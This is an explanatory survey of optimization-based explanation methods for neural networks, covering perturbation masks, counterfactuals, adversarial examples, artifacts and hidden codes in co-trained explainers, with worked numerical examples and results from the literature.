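# Optimization-based explanations that exploit the model they are meant to explain

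## How explanations are found by optimization, and two ways they can mislead

An optimization-based explanation is an account of a neural network's behavior that a computer finds by search. A researcher first chooses the form of the explanation, such as a mask showing which parts of a photograph mattered, an edited copy of the photograph, a short list of input features, or a paragraph of English. A program then generates candidates, improves them step by step, and keeps the one with the best score. The score also comes from a model, often the network under study and sometimes a second network trained alongside the program that produces the explanations. Many of these methods began with image classifiers and credit-scoring models, and newer ones explain large language models. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) describes one of the newer methods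 as common in developers' pre-release audits of models.

The *explained model* is the network whose behavior is in question. An *optimized explanation* is whatever the search returns, and the *decoder* is the model that maps it to a score. The explained model can be its own decoder. Problems arise because the search raises the decoder's score, but a person has to understand the result.

### Classifiers, scores and gradients

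A classifier takes an input and returns a *score* for each possible answer. The score s can be any number, and a fixed formula converts it to a probability. With two possible answers, the formula is p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), so a score of 0 means 50% and a score of 2.94 means 95%. The input is also a list of numbers. A color photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for image networks, has three color values per pixel, or 150,528 numbers in all, each from 0 (dark) to 1 (full brightness).

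The *gradient* of a score is a list of slopes, one per input, each giving how fast the score rises when that input rises and the others stay fixed. A computer gets all 150,528 slopes from one backward pass through the network. Training holds the examples fixed and uses gradients to adjust the weights, the numbers inside the network that determine what it computes, until the errors shrink. An explanation search instead holds the weights fixed and adjusts the input, or a mask over the input, until the score comes out as desired. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter and colleagues (2017) presented the two problems side by side and reported that any optimizer able to train the classifier seemed to work about equally well for finding the explanation.

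### The general objective

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, gave this practice a general form. On their account an explanation is a rule that predicts how a black box responds to certain inputs. Its faithfulness is then a matter of prediction error, and ordinary machine learning can look for a rule that is both accurate and simple. Written a little more broadly, to cover explanations that a separate model reads, the problem is to choose the explanation e that minimizes

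λ · R(e) + L(D(e), t)

D(e) is the decoder's output given the explanation e, and t is the output it should produce. The loss L measures how far D(e) is from t. R(e) is the size of the explanation, and the constant λ sets how much size counts.

For a perturbation mask, which marks how much of each pixel to keep and how much to delete or blur, R is the amount deleted and L is the score the original class still gets. For a *counterfactual*, an input changed as little as possible to get a different output, R is the distance between the original and changed inputs. Wachter and colleagues take L to be the squared gap between the actual and desired outputs, and they increase its weight until the gap is small enough. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) searches over subsets of the words in a text.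 It replaces the size penalty with a hard cap on how many words are kept, set between 5% and 50% of the text, and the loss is the confidence the model loses when it sees only those words.

Optimization is attractive because it measures the quality of an explanation as a number. Fong and Vedaldi complained that most earlier heatmaps came from heuristics and had unclear meanings. A mask that deletes part of an image represents a definite claim, which anyone can check by deleting that part and running the classifier again.

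The formula does not measure whether anyone understands the explanation, though. L depends on the decoder, and R is a crude stand-in for the human reader, since an explanation can be small, short, or close to the original and still mean nothing to anyone. A low total shows that the decoder responds to e in the desired way. It does not show that e explains to a person why the network behaves as it does, and more optimization may not help with that. Bazzani and Mossing trained networks to describe a language model's internal state in text, and the training reward kept improving while results on two of their tests improved early and then got worse.

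The loss may also measure something other than what people suppose. Hase and colleagues give the small example of a language model trained to judge the sentiment of single words. One can estimate how much each word matters by replacing it with a blank token and comparing the model's outputs. But the blank never occurred in training, so the model's output for it depends largely on accidents such as the random starting values of the weights. The estimated importance of a word therefore partly reflects those accidents. Inputs unlike anything in the training data, such as the blank, are called *out-of-distribution*, and many explanation searches feed the decoder almost only inputs of this kind.

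### How invisible changes add up

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that this is a practical worry. They maximized a network's prediction error to find changes to an image that a person could hardly perceive but that made the network misclassify it. Such an altered input is called an *adversarial example*. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the usual formal definition, an input x̃ that gets a wrong output although its distance ‖x − x̃‖ from a real example x is very small.

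Researchers first suspected that the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks was to blame. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that a weighted sum is enough. Take a scorer s = w·x + b, which multiplies each of the 150,528 inputs by its own weight, adds up the products and adds a constant. Let the weights have an average size of 0.001, some positive and some negative. Now lower every input that has a positive weight by 0.02, and raise every input that has a negative weight by 0.02. Each change reduces the score slightly and none of them cancel, so the total reduction is

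0.02 × 0.001 × 150,528 ≈ 3.01

If the score began at 2.94, it ends at −0.07, and the probability falls from 95% to 48%. Each value has moved by about five of the usual 256 brightness levels, and no single change is visible.

The effect depends on the direction of the changes. If a coin toss decides whether each input goes up or down by 0.02, the effects mostly cancel. With every weight at a size of 0.001, the typical shift in the score is 0.02 × 0.001 × √150,528, or about 0.008, and the probability moves by less than 0.05 percentage points. Testing the scorer with random noise would therefore almost never expose the weakness. A search that follows the gradient finds it at the first step, because the gradient of a linear scorer is its list of weights.

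Goodfellow and colleagues ran the same attack on a real linear model, a logistic regression that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. A worst-case change of 0.25 per pixel raised the error rate to 99%. That change is much larger than 0.02, though people can still read the digits. The method is exact for this model, meaning that no other change within the same limit does more damage. Yet an observer would not readily connect the resulting pattern with the difference between a 3 and a 7.

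A counterfactual explanation of the photograph's 95% score is the nearest image to which the scorer would give even odds. With ordinary straight-line distance, this image can be found with a formula: each input moves by the required change in score times its own weight, divided by the sum of all the squared weights. If every weight has size 0.001, each input moves by 2.94 × 0.001 / 0.1505, or about 0.0195. The best possible counterfactual is therefore the invisible perturbation again. Wachter and colleagues noticed this connection early, calling an adversarial perturbation "a counterfactual by a different name". Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues later proved in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (2021) that Wachter's objective returns the same answer as two standard attacks when the model is locally linear and the constants take certain values.

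Penalizing the size of a change differently can favor a different explanation, but this helps only up to a point. Driving a patch of 32 by 32 pixels, which holds 3,072 inputs, from one extreme of brightness to the other can also shift the score by about 3. The patch is seven times as far from the original as the faint change spread over the whole image by straight-line distance (55 against 7.8), but nearly the same distance by the sum of absolute changes (3,072 against 3,011). Wachter and colleagues recommended a version of the second measure because it favors changing a few variables, which people can take in, while most work on attacks used measures that favor tiny changes to many. Changing only a few variables helps with a loan application that has six entries. It helps little with the photograph, because the patch's pixels would follow the signs of the weights and most likely form a square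 of colored static, which would be visible but no easier to understand.

### Artifacts and hidden codes

In the worked example, the scorer did not change, and the search found a weak spot in it. An *artifact* is a pattern that moves a network's output but would almost never occur in its normal inputs. The faint perturbation is one example, and other artifacts are plainly visible. Fong and Vedaldi found that a simple search for masks strongly tends to produce them. This is the characteristic failure when the decoder is *frozen*, meaning that its weights no longer change. The search finds a pattern that moves the output, but that pattern may have played no part in the network's answer to the original photograph.

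A *hidden code* is information in an explanation that the decoder uses but a person reading the explanation at face value misses. Suppose an explainer may show one pixel from a 28-by-28 picture of a handwritten digit, and a decoder has to name the digit from it. The pixel's brightness is almost useless for this, but the explainer can choose among 784 positions and needs only ten to encode the digit: the top left corner for 0, the next pixel for 1, and so on. A decoder that has learned this code names every digit correctly, while a person looking at the pixel learns almost nothing about the digit. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) proved that a common training objective favors codes like this one whenever the input fully determines the answer and there are at least as many features as answers.

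A hidden code contains real information. The dot identifies the digit, and a person would need only the key to read it. Inspecting an artifact more closely, by contrast, may reveal nothing about the original case.

Codes form most easily when the decoder is *co-trained*, that is, when it learns together with the explainer. A frozen decoder leaves e as the only unknown, and the search has to make do with whatever odd sensitivities the decoder already has. In co-training, researchers adjust an explainer E and a decoder D at the same time to minimize the average, over many inputs x, of

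λ · R(E(x)) + L(D(E(x)), t)

Any convention that E and D come to share lowers this number, and the loss term does not favor plain English or recognizable shapes over a private code. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that nothing in their reconstruction objective requires the text to be readable.

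A hidden signal can work without co-training. In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) could drive an already trained decoder with a faint pattern they had computed themselves, though a fainter one was enough as joint training went on. Steganography means hiding messages in innocent-looking objects, and Goodfellow and colleagues had already described the linear effect as a sort of "accidental steganography". Co-training pushes the explainer and the decoder to make it systematic.

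Avoiding one of these failures can cause the other. Jethani and colleagues describe this trade-off for a *selector*, a network that picks the few input features to show as the explanation. If the original classifier scores the selection, it receives mostly blanked inputs unlike its training data, so its output is hard to interpret. Training a new predictor on blanked inputs avoids this problem, but the predictor can then learn a code in which the choice of features itself indicates the label.

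Both failures can occur when everyone involved is honest. By contrast, *Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2021) shows how a dishonest developer can build a biased model so that an explanation method that nobody has tampered with makes it look fair.

### The families of methods

The decoder is less obvious in one family of methods. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) searches a network for the variables of a simpler algorithm that people can follow. Gradient descent finds a map between those variables and the network's *activations*, the lists of numbers it computes at its intermediate layers. To test the map, researchers change the value of one variable, translate the change into activations and run the rest of the frozen network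 from there. The score is high if the output changes as the algorithm predicts. A high score is easy to get if the map is flexible enough. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) reports scores of 100% on untrained language models with random weights.

| Family | What the search or training adjusts | Decoder | Main threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation masks | How much of each pixel to keep | Explained classifier, frozen | Artifact |
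| Counterfactuals | The input, or a generator's settings for it | Explained classifier, frozen | Artifact, often an adversarial example |
| Searches over subsets of words | Which words stay | Explained model, frozen | Artifact, through out-of-distribution inputs |
| Feature selectors | The selector network | A new predictor, co-trained; in some versions the explained model, frozen | Hidden code; artifact in the frozen versions |
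| Images rewritten by a network | The rewriting network | A second network that restores the original, co-trained | Hidden code |
| Variables inside a network | The map between variables and activations | Explained model, frozen, running on altered activations | Closest to artifact: a flexible map can fit almost any algorithm |
| Text explanations of activations | The network that writes the text | A second network that rebuilds the activation, co-trained | Hidden code |

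## Perturbation masks that trigger artifacts in the classifier

A perturbation mask gives each pixel u of a photograph x₀ a number m(u) between 0 and 1. At 1 the pixel stays as it is, at 0 the program deletes it, and in between the program deletes it partly. Fong and Vedaldi search for masks in two ways, which they call games. The *deletion game* looks for the smallest deletion that makes the classifier's probability for a class c collapse, by minimizing

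λ · ‖1 − m‖₁ + f_c(Φ(x₀; m))

Φ(x₀; m) is the edited photograph, f_c is the probability of class c, and ‖1 − m‖₁ is the total amount deleted. The *preservation game* looks for the smallest part of the photograph that keeps the probability high, by minimizing

λ · ‖m‖₁ − f_c(Φ(x₀; m))

The two games can produce quite different results for the same photograph. Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, show both for a picture of seals. Part of one seal's face, including the whiskers, kept the classifier over 90% confident, though Dabkowski and Gal thought even a person would struggle to recognize the fragment. Removing the label required deleting a much larger region.

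A classifier needs a value for every pixel, so a program cannot delete one without putting something in its place. Fong and Vedaldi tried three replacements:

- **Constant color:** the pixel becomes m(u) · x₀(u) + (1 − m(u)) · μ₀, where μ₀ is an average color.
- **Noise:** the same mixture, with a random value in place of μ₀.
- **Blur:** the pixel becomes a weighted average of its surroundings. The width of the blur grows as m(u) falls, up to 10 pixels. (The printed formula has it growing with m(u), evidently a slip.)

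### What the search found on GoogLeNet

The explained model was GoogLeNet, a classifier trained on the ImageNet collection of labeled photographs. For a picture of a cup, the search used all three kinds of deletion together and tried to lower the scores of the top five classes at once. It returned a mask with highly structured swirls along the cup's rim, which stopped GoogLeNet from recognizing the picture correctly. For a picture of a pole against the sky, the search used only constant color. The resulting mask left the pole intact and put sharp, unnatural marks in the sky. Someone who trusted this mask would conclude that GoogLeNet had based its answer on patches of sky.

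The listed settings for these masks include some weight on a smoothness penalty, though people often describe the masks as coming from an unregularized search. In the sky example, the weight is the same as in the final method, so the penalty was evidently not enough by itself to prevent artifacts.

The penalty on size does not help either, and may favor the artifact. Take the linear scorer from the worked example, with 150,528 inputs and weights of size 0.001, half of them positive. Let the photograph have a uniform brightness of 0.8 and the fill a brightness of 0.45. A mask that keeps 88% of every value with a positive weight, and all of the others, darkens half the values by about 0.04 and lowers the score by about 3. It deletes only 6% of the picture. Deleting an object that covers a fifth of the picture incurs more than three times the penalty. Fong and Vedaldi use one mask value for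 all three colors of a pixel. If the weights are unrelated across colors, this roughly doubles the penalty for the artifact, but that is still less than the penalty for deleting the object.

Blur would prevent this trick because a blurred patch of uniform brightness, such as an empty sky, looks the same as before, whatever the mask. A constant fill makes the mask's outline visible wherever the fill differs from the original. Noise adds its own contrasts, and if the random values stay the same from step to step, the search can reveal the ones that move the score in the desired direction. Fong and Vedaldi found constant color and noise more prone to artifacts, which they attributed to sharp color contrasts, and made blur their default. But Dabkowski and Gal point out that in a picture of a seashore or mountains, where the evidence lies in broad shapes, blurring leaves much of it in place.

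### Restricting the shape of the mask

Fong and Vedaldi regard artifacts as informative about a network but wanted to describe its behavior under normal conditions. Their final version of the deletion game minimizes

λ₁ · ‖1 − m‖₁ + λ₂ · Σ ‖∇m(u)‖^β + E_τ[ f_c(Φ(x₀(· − τ); M)) ]

with three changes from the simple version. The first is *jitter*. The term E_τ is an average over small random shifts τ, of zero to three pixels, between the photograph and the mask. A pattern that works only when it lines up exactly with the rim of a cup loses its effect when the picture moves. Jitter does little against a mark thirty pixels wide.

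The *total-variation penalty*, the sum in the middle, grows with the differences between neighboring mask values. With β = 3, a single jump from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the penalty, while ten steps of 0.1 add only 0.01 in total. Speckle adds to the penalty at nearly every pixel, and a blob with a soft border adds almost nothing. The search can still produce fine or sharp patterns if they improve the score enough to outweigh the penalty.

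Using a coarse mask limits the search more firmly. The search adjusts only a 28 by 28 grid of values, which is enlarged eight times and smoothed to produce M, the full 224 by 224 pixel mask. This reduces the number of adjustable values from 50,176 to 784 and prevents the mask from containing a line much thinner than eight pixels. In the *Supplementary Materials for "Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation"*, Fong and Vedaldi add that they also softened the edge of the circular mask from which the search starts, to avoid triggering artifacts.

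To test whether their masks depended on artifacts, Fong and Vedaldi blurred the masks further, cut them into plain on-off shapes, and applied them to 5,000 images with all three kinds of deletion. The classifier's scores fell quickly each time. A mask that relied on delicate shading or on one kind of fill should have failed this test, so the result is fairly good evidence that the regions themselves mattered. Some masks also led to claims that could be checked by hand. For example, the mask for a "chocolate sauce" picture covered a spoon, and deleting the spoon lowered the score more than deleting the jar of sauce.

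A smooth mask cannot capture fine detail, such as a thin wire against a wall, and Fong and Vedaldi noticed that their method gave no useful map when objects were very small. In the pointing game, which tests whether the strongest point of a map falls on the named object, their method was right in 37.5% of cases on a subset of the COCO photographs. Always pointing at the center scored 27.9%, and sliding a blurred disc across the picture scored 45.4%. They had not expected their method to do well on this test, since the smallest deletion that destroys a label need not lie on the object.

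The mask also depends on how the penalties are weighted against one another. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi, 2019) removes this choice by fixing the area in advance. It searches for the mask that gives the highest class score for a given area, such as 10% of the picture, and repeats this for areas from 5% to 80%. The *extremal perturbation* is the smallest mask whose score reaches a chosen level, usually the score of the whole picture.

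To enforce the area a, the program sorts the mask values and penalizes differences from a list in which a fraction 1 − a are 0 and the rest are 1. This also rules out faint masks like the one that fooled the linear scorer, because their values of 0.88 are neither 0 nor 1. To keep the mask smooth, the program sets each value to the largest of the nearby grid values after a fixed, gently sloping kernel has scaled them down by distance, so the mask can never change faster than the kernel does.

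On the PASCAL photographs with the VGG16 network, extremal perturbations scored 88.0% in the pointing game, against 86.6% for Grad-CAM, a standard method that builds a heatmap from a late layer's activations and gradients. On COCO they scored 51.5%, against 54.2% for Grad-CAM. For 98.45% of ImageNet validation images, a larger mask area gave at least as high a classifier score as a smaller one, for areas below the extremal one. One would expect this if enlarging the mask gradually added real evidence.

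One example from Fong and colleagues is harder to interpret. The classifier scored a porcupine picture higher when all but about 15% of it was blurred than when the whole picture was visible. The blurring may have removed distracting background. But the search was maximizing the score, so it could also have exceeded the original score by finding a quirk of the classifier. Fong and colleagues say that no smaller mask reaches the same score, but this holds only among sufficiently smooth masks, and only if gradient descent found the best one.

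### What the fill adds

Even a perfectly smooth mask has to fill the region it removes with something, and the fill can itself affect the classifier's output. Dabkowski and Gal call this "introduced evidence". For example, a green fill may suggest grass and so raise the probability of animals that often appear on grass, such as giraffes. In an extreme case they show, a mask changed a picture of a tabby cat almost imperceptibly, yet the classifier could no longer recognize the cat.

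*A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Black-box Model Decisions* (2021) points out that, more generally, masked pictures are out-of-distribution, whereas people want to know how the classifier behaves on realistic ones. In *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022) point out that both the shape of the hole and the color of the fill can carry a signal. For instance, a gray hole in the shape of a cat still looks like a cat. Balasubramanian and Feizi apply the mask to the network's intermediate layers as well as to the picture, so that the network processes only the uncovered part, and report that this greatly reduces the influence of the mask's shape and color.

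Hase and colleagues think the usual complaint needs a better argument. If replacing a word lowers a trained model's confidence, they say, the replacement clearly caused the drop. The problem, as their blank token example shows, is that people expect the explanation to show only what the model learned from its data. They propose adding a heavily masked copy of every example during training, so that masked inputs are no longer unusual. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six text datasets. The loss seems small, but the method has to be applied during training. Using it for a classifier already in use would mean retraining, so the explanation would describe a different classifier.

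Another remedy is to have a generative model fill the masked region with something plausible. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of explanation methods, calls this the principled fix, though it requires a second model whose own validity someone has to check. Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation*, fill the region with noise instead, because a good generative model may restore what the mask deleted. If the model can redraw a dog's nose from the rest of the dog, deleting the nose will appear to make no difference.

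Dabkowski and Gal randomized the fill for the masked region so that a mask couldn't be tailored to one kind of fill. Half the time they used a strongly blurred copy of the picture, and otherwise a random color with noise. Instead of searching for a mask separately for each picture, they trained a network on 250,000 ImageNet photographs to produce one in a single pass, while keeping the classifier frozen. A search on one picture can exploit anything peculiar to that picture. This is harder for a network that has to use the same weights for every picture, a constraint that Dabkowski and Gal describe as acting like a regularizer. They concede that the network could still learn adversarial masks in theory.

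*Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) takes seriously the possibility that masks trigger artifacts in the classifier, and distinguishes two ways of training a masking network. A network trained against one fixed classifier can learn perturbations specific to that classifier. Training against a pool of classifiers that keep learning makes it harder for the network to rely on such perturbations, but the resulting map shows what any classifier might use, so it no longer explains one particular classifier.

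Dabkowski and Gal also proposed a test that keeps a mask's pattern from influencing the classifier. They draw the tightest rectangle around the region the mask keeps, crop the original photograph to it, enlarge the crop and give it to the classifier. The classifier therefore receives only untouched pixels, without the mask's swirls and speckle. The score is log a − log p, where a is the crop's area as a fraction of the picture (counted as at least 0.05) and p is the probability of the class. Lower scores are better. A crop of a quarter of the picture that keeps a probability of 0.9 scores about −1.3. The test is coarse because a rectangle around an object such as a bicycle also includes a lot of background.

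### Fine masks without smoothing

In medical pictures the evidence may be a lesion only a few pixels wide, which a smooth mask would miss. Wagner, Köhler and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, therefore let the search adjust every pixel and color separately and put the restriction inside the network. They want to prevent "adversarial evidence", meaning evidence that the search itself has created. Their rule is that the edited picture may activate a neuron only as far as the original picture did. If h(x) is a neuron's activation for the original and h(e) its activation for the edited picture, then

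0 ≤ h(e) ≤ h(x) when h(x) ≥ 0, and h(x) ≤ h(e) ≤ 0 otherwise

The search cannot gain by making a neuron that detects wheels respond at a place in the picture where it did not already respond. To enforce this rule, the program computes the classifier's output as usual, then sets the gradient to zero at any neuron that breaks the rule as it passes gradients back. This leaves the classifier unchanged and adds no setting to tune. The rule holds only approximately, because a zero gradient stops the search from pushing a neuron further but does not pull it back.

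Wagner and colleagues tested the filter by asking for explanations of classes that were absent from the image. For each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, they took the class to which the network gave the lowest probability, started from a gray picture, and let the search add pixels from the photograph to raise that class's probability. They set the size penalty to zero to make artifacts as easy as possible to produce. Without the filter, the search produced a picture classified as the absent class for all 1,000 photographs on each of four networks. In one case, it turned a photograph of an agama, a kind of lizard, into a picture that the network classified as a limousine with probability 1. With the filter, it succeeded for 0.2% of the photographs on VGG16 and for none on AlexNet, ResNet50 and GoogLeNet. This is strong evidence that the filter suppresses such artifacts, because the photographs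 did not contain the classes being explained. It does not establish that a mask for a class that is present picks out the features that mattered most.

Wagner and colleagues report a deletion score for their masks. This score is the area under the curve of the classifier's class probability as pixels are removed in order of their supposed importance, so lower is better. Their masks scored 0.064 on ResNet50, and the best of four rival methods scored 0.108. The comparison rather favors their masks, because they came from a search for pixels whose deletion lowers that same probability. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* makes the broader point that such scores can come entirely from a network failing on unnatural inputs.

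Their medical test is more independent. It used 89 photographs of the retina on which four experts had marked lesions, and it counted a lesion as found when the mask and the marking overlapped by half. As one would expect from a finer mask, their method detected small red dots better than an earlier method that used coarse heatmaps, with a sensitivity of 86% against 50%. The earlier method did better on larger lesions, with 97.2% against 90.5% for hemorrhages.

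Kolek and colleagues get detail in another way, by masking wavelet or shearlet coefficients instead of pixels. A *wavelet* transform rewrites a picture as a list of coefficients, each giving the strength of a small ripple of a certain size at a certain place. *Shearlets* are similar but have elongated shapes at many angles, so they describe edges more efficiently. The search sets how much of each coefficient to keep, and the program turns the result back into a picture. This picture can keep the strings of a harp and leave out the child playing it, even where the two overlap.

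They identify artifacts with edges that appear in the explanation but not in the original, and prove that masking shearlet coefficients cannot create any. The proof is short. Where a picture has no edge, its coefficients shrink extremely fast as the ripples get finer. A mask multiplies each coefficient by a number between 0 and 1, so the coefficients still shrink at least as fast, and no edge can arise. They prove a similar result for wavelets. Both theorems concern idealized continuous pictures, so Kolek and colleagues also measured what happens with real ones. Their *hallucination score* is

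number of edge pixels in the explanation but not in the original ÷ number of edge pixels in the original

If the original image has 2,000 edge pixels and the explanation adds 400 new ones, the score is 0.2. In one example, an unconstrained pixel mask created an artificial barn in a photograph that the classifier had correctly labeled "barn".

Kolek and colleagues compared the methods on 500 ImageNet photographs using the ResNet18 network. Pixel masks without smoothing had extremely high hallucination scores, while the smooth masks of Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi had scores very close to zero. Wavelet and shearlet masks scored moderately higher than the smooth masks on average, but had far fewer bad cases than the pixel masks without smoothing. Kolek and colleagues also divided the share of the class probability that survives masking by the share of the picture's information that survives. The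 pixel masks without smoothing ranked first on one version of this measure, so using it alone would have favored the method with the highest hallucination scores.

The hallucination score counts only edges strong enough for an edge detector to find, so it could probably miss a faint pattern like the one on the tabby cat. The theorems apply to the cleaned picture that people see, but during the search the classifier receives a version with noise in place of the deleted coefficients. Shearlet masks are also slow, taking 54 seconds per picture, compared with 12 for smooth masks and 0.13 for Grad-CAM.

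### Vision transformers

Most of these experiments used convolutional networks, which scan a picture with small filters. Many newer classifiers are *vision transformers*, which cut the picture into patches and process them much as a language model processes words. Balasubramanian and Feizi note that fills cause the same problem in these models. Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, searched for masks on a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, and a convolutional network, ResNet-101. Because a network may treat even a plain-colored patch as informative, their search averages the result over several fills.

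Their method optimizes the deletion and preservation games together. Each pixel has a weight that spreads to its neighbors, and the search adjusts both the weight and how far it spreads. The objective rewards wide spreading, but the mask can have a sharp border where that improves the score enough. They tested the method on 500 ImageNet photographs by ranking the pixels, keeping or deleting the top 5%, 10% and so on up to 95%, and averaging the drop in class probability.

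| Method | ResNet-101: loss when keeping top pixels (lower is better) | ResNet-101: loss when deleting them (higher is better) | ViT-B/16: keeping | ViT-B/16: deleting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brinner and Zarrieß | 0.196 | 0.612 | 0.139 | 0.596 |
| Fong and Vedaldi | 0.260 | 0.605 | 0.174 | 0.572 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.197 | 0.600 | 0.161 | 0.640 |
| Transition attention maps (transformers only) | – | – | 0.146 | 0.658 |

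The new masks beat those of Fong and Vedaldi on all four scores. On the convolutional network, they barely beat Grad-CAM, which needs no search. On the transformer, two methods without a search did better at deletion. None of these scores separates real evidence from artifacts, because all four come from running the classifier on masked pictures.

Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, return to a full-resolution mask for both transformers and convolutional networks. To prevent artifacts, they replace deleted pixels with a mixture of a blurred copy and a heavily distorted copy of the same photograph. The blurred copy preserves the general layout, and the distorted copy keeps the search from relying on leftover colors and textures. At every step, they also randomly crop, rotate, flip, blur or recolor the edited picture, which changes it much more than Fong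 and Vedaldi's shift of a few pixels.

Trędowicz and colleagues also changed the goal of the search to minimizing the squared distance between the classifier's outputs for the edited and original pictures. A mask that pushes the score above its original value is therefore penalized, which removes the incentive behind results like the porcupine's. They report that the masks stay much the same when the search starts from different random values. This is evidence against accidental patterns, but a weakness in the classifier strong enough to attract every run would also produce consistent masks. They also find that different architectures often yield different regions that preserve the output about equally well. They take this to mean that the architectures rely on different evidence, but the regions would also differ if each mask were partly fitted to the quirks of its own network.

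## Generated counterfactuals that turn out to be adversarial examples

A mask can only take things away from a photograph. A counterfactual search may set any pixel to any value, so it has more ways to exploit a classifier. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* gives the usual form of the search. For an input x, a classifier f and a desired output y′, it looks for the changed input x′ that solves

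min over x′, max over λ:  λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The squared term is the gap between the current output and y′, and d is the distance between the changed input and the original. The program raises λ until the gap is small enough. Because a search can get stuck, the program starts from several random points and keeps the best result.

An attacker solves almost the same problem. One common objective for attacks, as Elliott, Law and Russell (2021) write it in *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball*, is

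(M(x′) − T)² + λ · ‖x′ − x‖²

M(x′) is the score of the original class minus the highest score of any other class, so it is negative once the label has changed. T is a negative target. The constant λ multiplies a different term here than in the other formula, but in both it only sets the balance between changing the output and staying close to the original input. The two formulas can differ in how they measure distance.

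### A loan application and a photograph

Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by how much that feature normally varies:

d(x, x′) = Σ |x_k − x′_k| / MAD_k

MAD_k is the *median absolute deviation* of feature k, the typical gap between a person's value and the median value. Suppose a lender's model adds up five features, and an applicant with an income of £30,000 falls 1.5 points short of a loan. With invented weights, the options are:

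| Feature | Effect on the score | MAD | Change needed if nothing else changes | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | +0.1 per £1,000 | £12,000 | £15,000 more | 1.25 |
| Debt | −0.15 per £1,000 | £4,000 | £10,000 less | 2.5 |
| Late payments | −0.5 each | 1 | 3 fewer | 3 |
| Years in current job | +0.1 per year | 3 | 15 more | 5 |
| Age | +0.01 per year | 10 | 150 more | 15 |

The search returns the smallest change, an income of £45,000. A combination of several changes would be larger. The applicant gets one sentence of advice in terms they already understand.

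In the photograph from the earlier worked example, lowering the score by 2.94 requires changing at least 2,940 color values, even if each moves from one extreme to the other. Dividing by the MAD makes no difference if all the values vary about equally. The search still solves its problem exactly, but nobody can use a list of that many color values.

Counterfactual searches on tabular data can also return nonsense, but it is easier to fix. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. With plain squared distance, the search returned values such as 0.3 and −1.0 for race, which the data recorded only as 0 or 1. Once they forced race to be 0 or 1, it returned a grade average of 8.4 for one student and −1.6 for another. Dividing each variable's distance by its median absolute deviation (MAD)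 fixed the grade averages, and one student's counterfactual then changed only the exam score, to 34.0. For both black students in the example, the counterfactual also changed their race to white, which showed that the prediction depended on race.

These repairs were possible because the rules for a valid table fit in a few lines. No one can write down such rules for photographs. A rule can keep every color value between 0 and 1, but nearly all the images that satisfy it are random noise. Wachter and colleagues suspected that adversarial images lie slightly outside the space of real images, and they concluded that a counterfactual must be both close to the original and from a "possible world". They wanted more research on how to characterize the space of real images before anyone relied on counterfactuals to explain images. Most later work supplies the missing rules through the classifier,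 the distance measure, or a model of what photographs look like.

### Classifiers trained to resist attack

Ordinary training reduces the loss ℓ on each example. *Adversarial training* reduces it on the worst input near each example:

min over w, of the average of  max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε:  ℓ(f_w(x + δ), y)

At each training step, the program attacks the current network, then adjusts the weights w so that the network labels the attacked image correctly. An attacker who can change each input to the linear scorer by up to 0.02 can lower the score by 0.02 times the sum of the weights' absolute values, or about 3. Training against this attacker penalizes that sum, so flipping the new scorer's decision takes a larger change. Researchers have found that in image networks these larger changes often resemble features of the target class.

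Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space*, build on this. Their search takes a photograph, a target class and a robust classifier. It raises the probability of the target class as far as possible while keeping the change δ within a limit:

(Σ |δ_k|^1.5)^(2/3) ≤ r

This measure is a compromise between the sum of absolute changes and straight-line distance. The output is an edited photograph.

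Some of the edits exposed faults in the classifier. When the target was "granny smith", an apple variety, the search added marks that looked like text. Boreiko and colleagues traced these to iStockphoto watermarks on many of the training photographs for that class. For "white shark", it was easier for the search to add something like the bars of a cage than to turn part of the picture into a shark, and the training set did contain photographs of sharks with cages. These explanations are valuable because they lead to checkable claims about the training data.

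In *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022) later tested the method on 1,000-class ImageNet photographs with a robust ResNet-50, which gave the edited images an average probability of 0.945 for the target class. The images had an *FID* of 25.6. FID compares the statistics of generated and real images, as represented by another network, and lower values mean greater realism.

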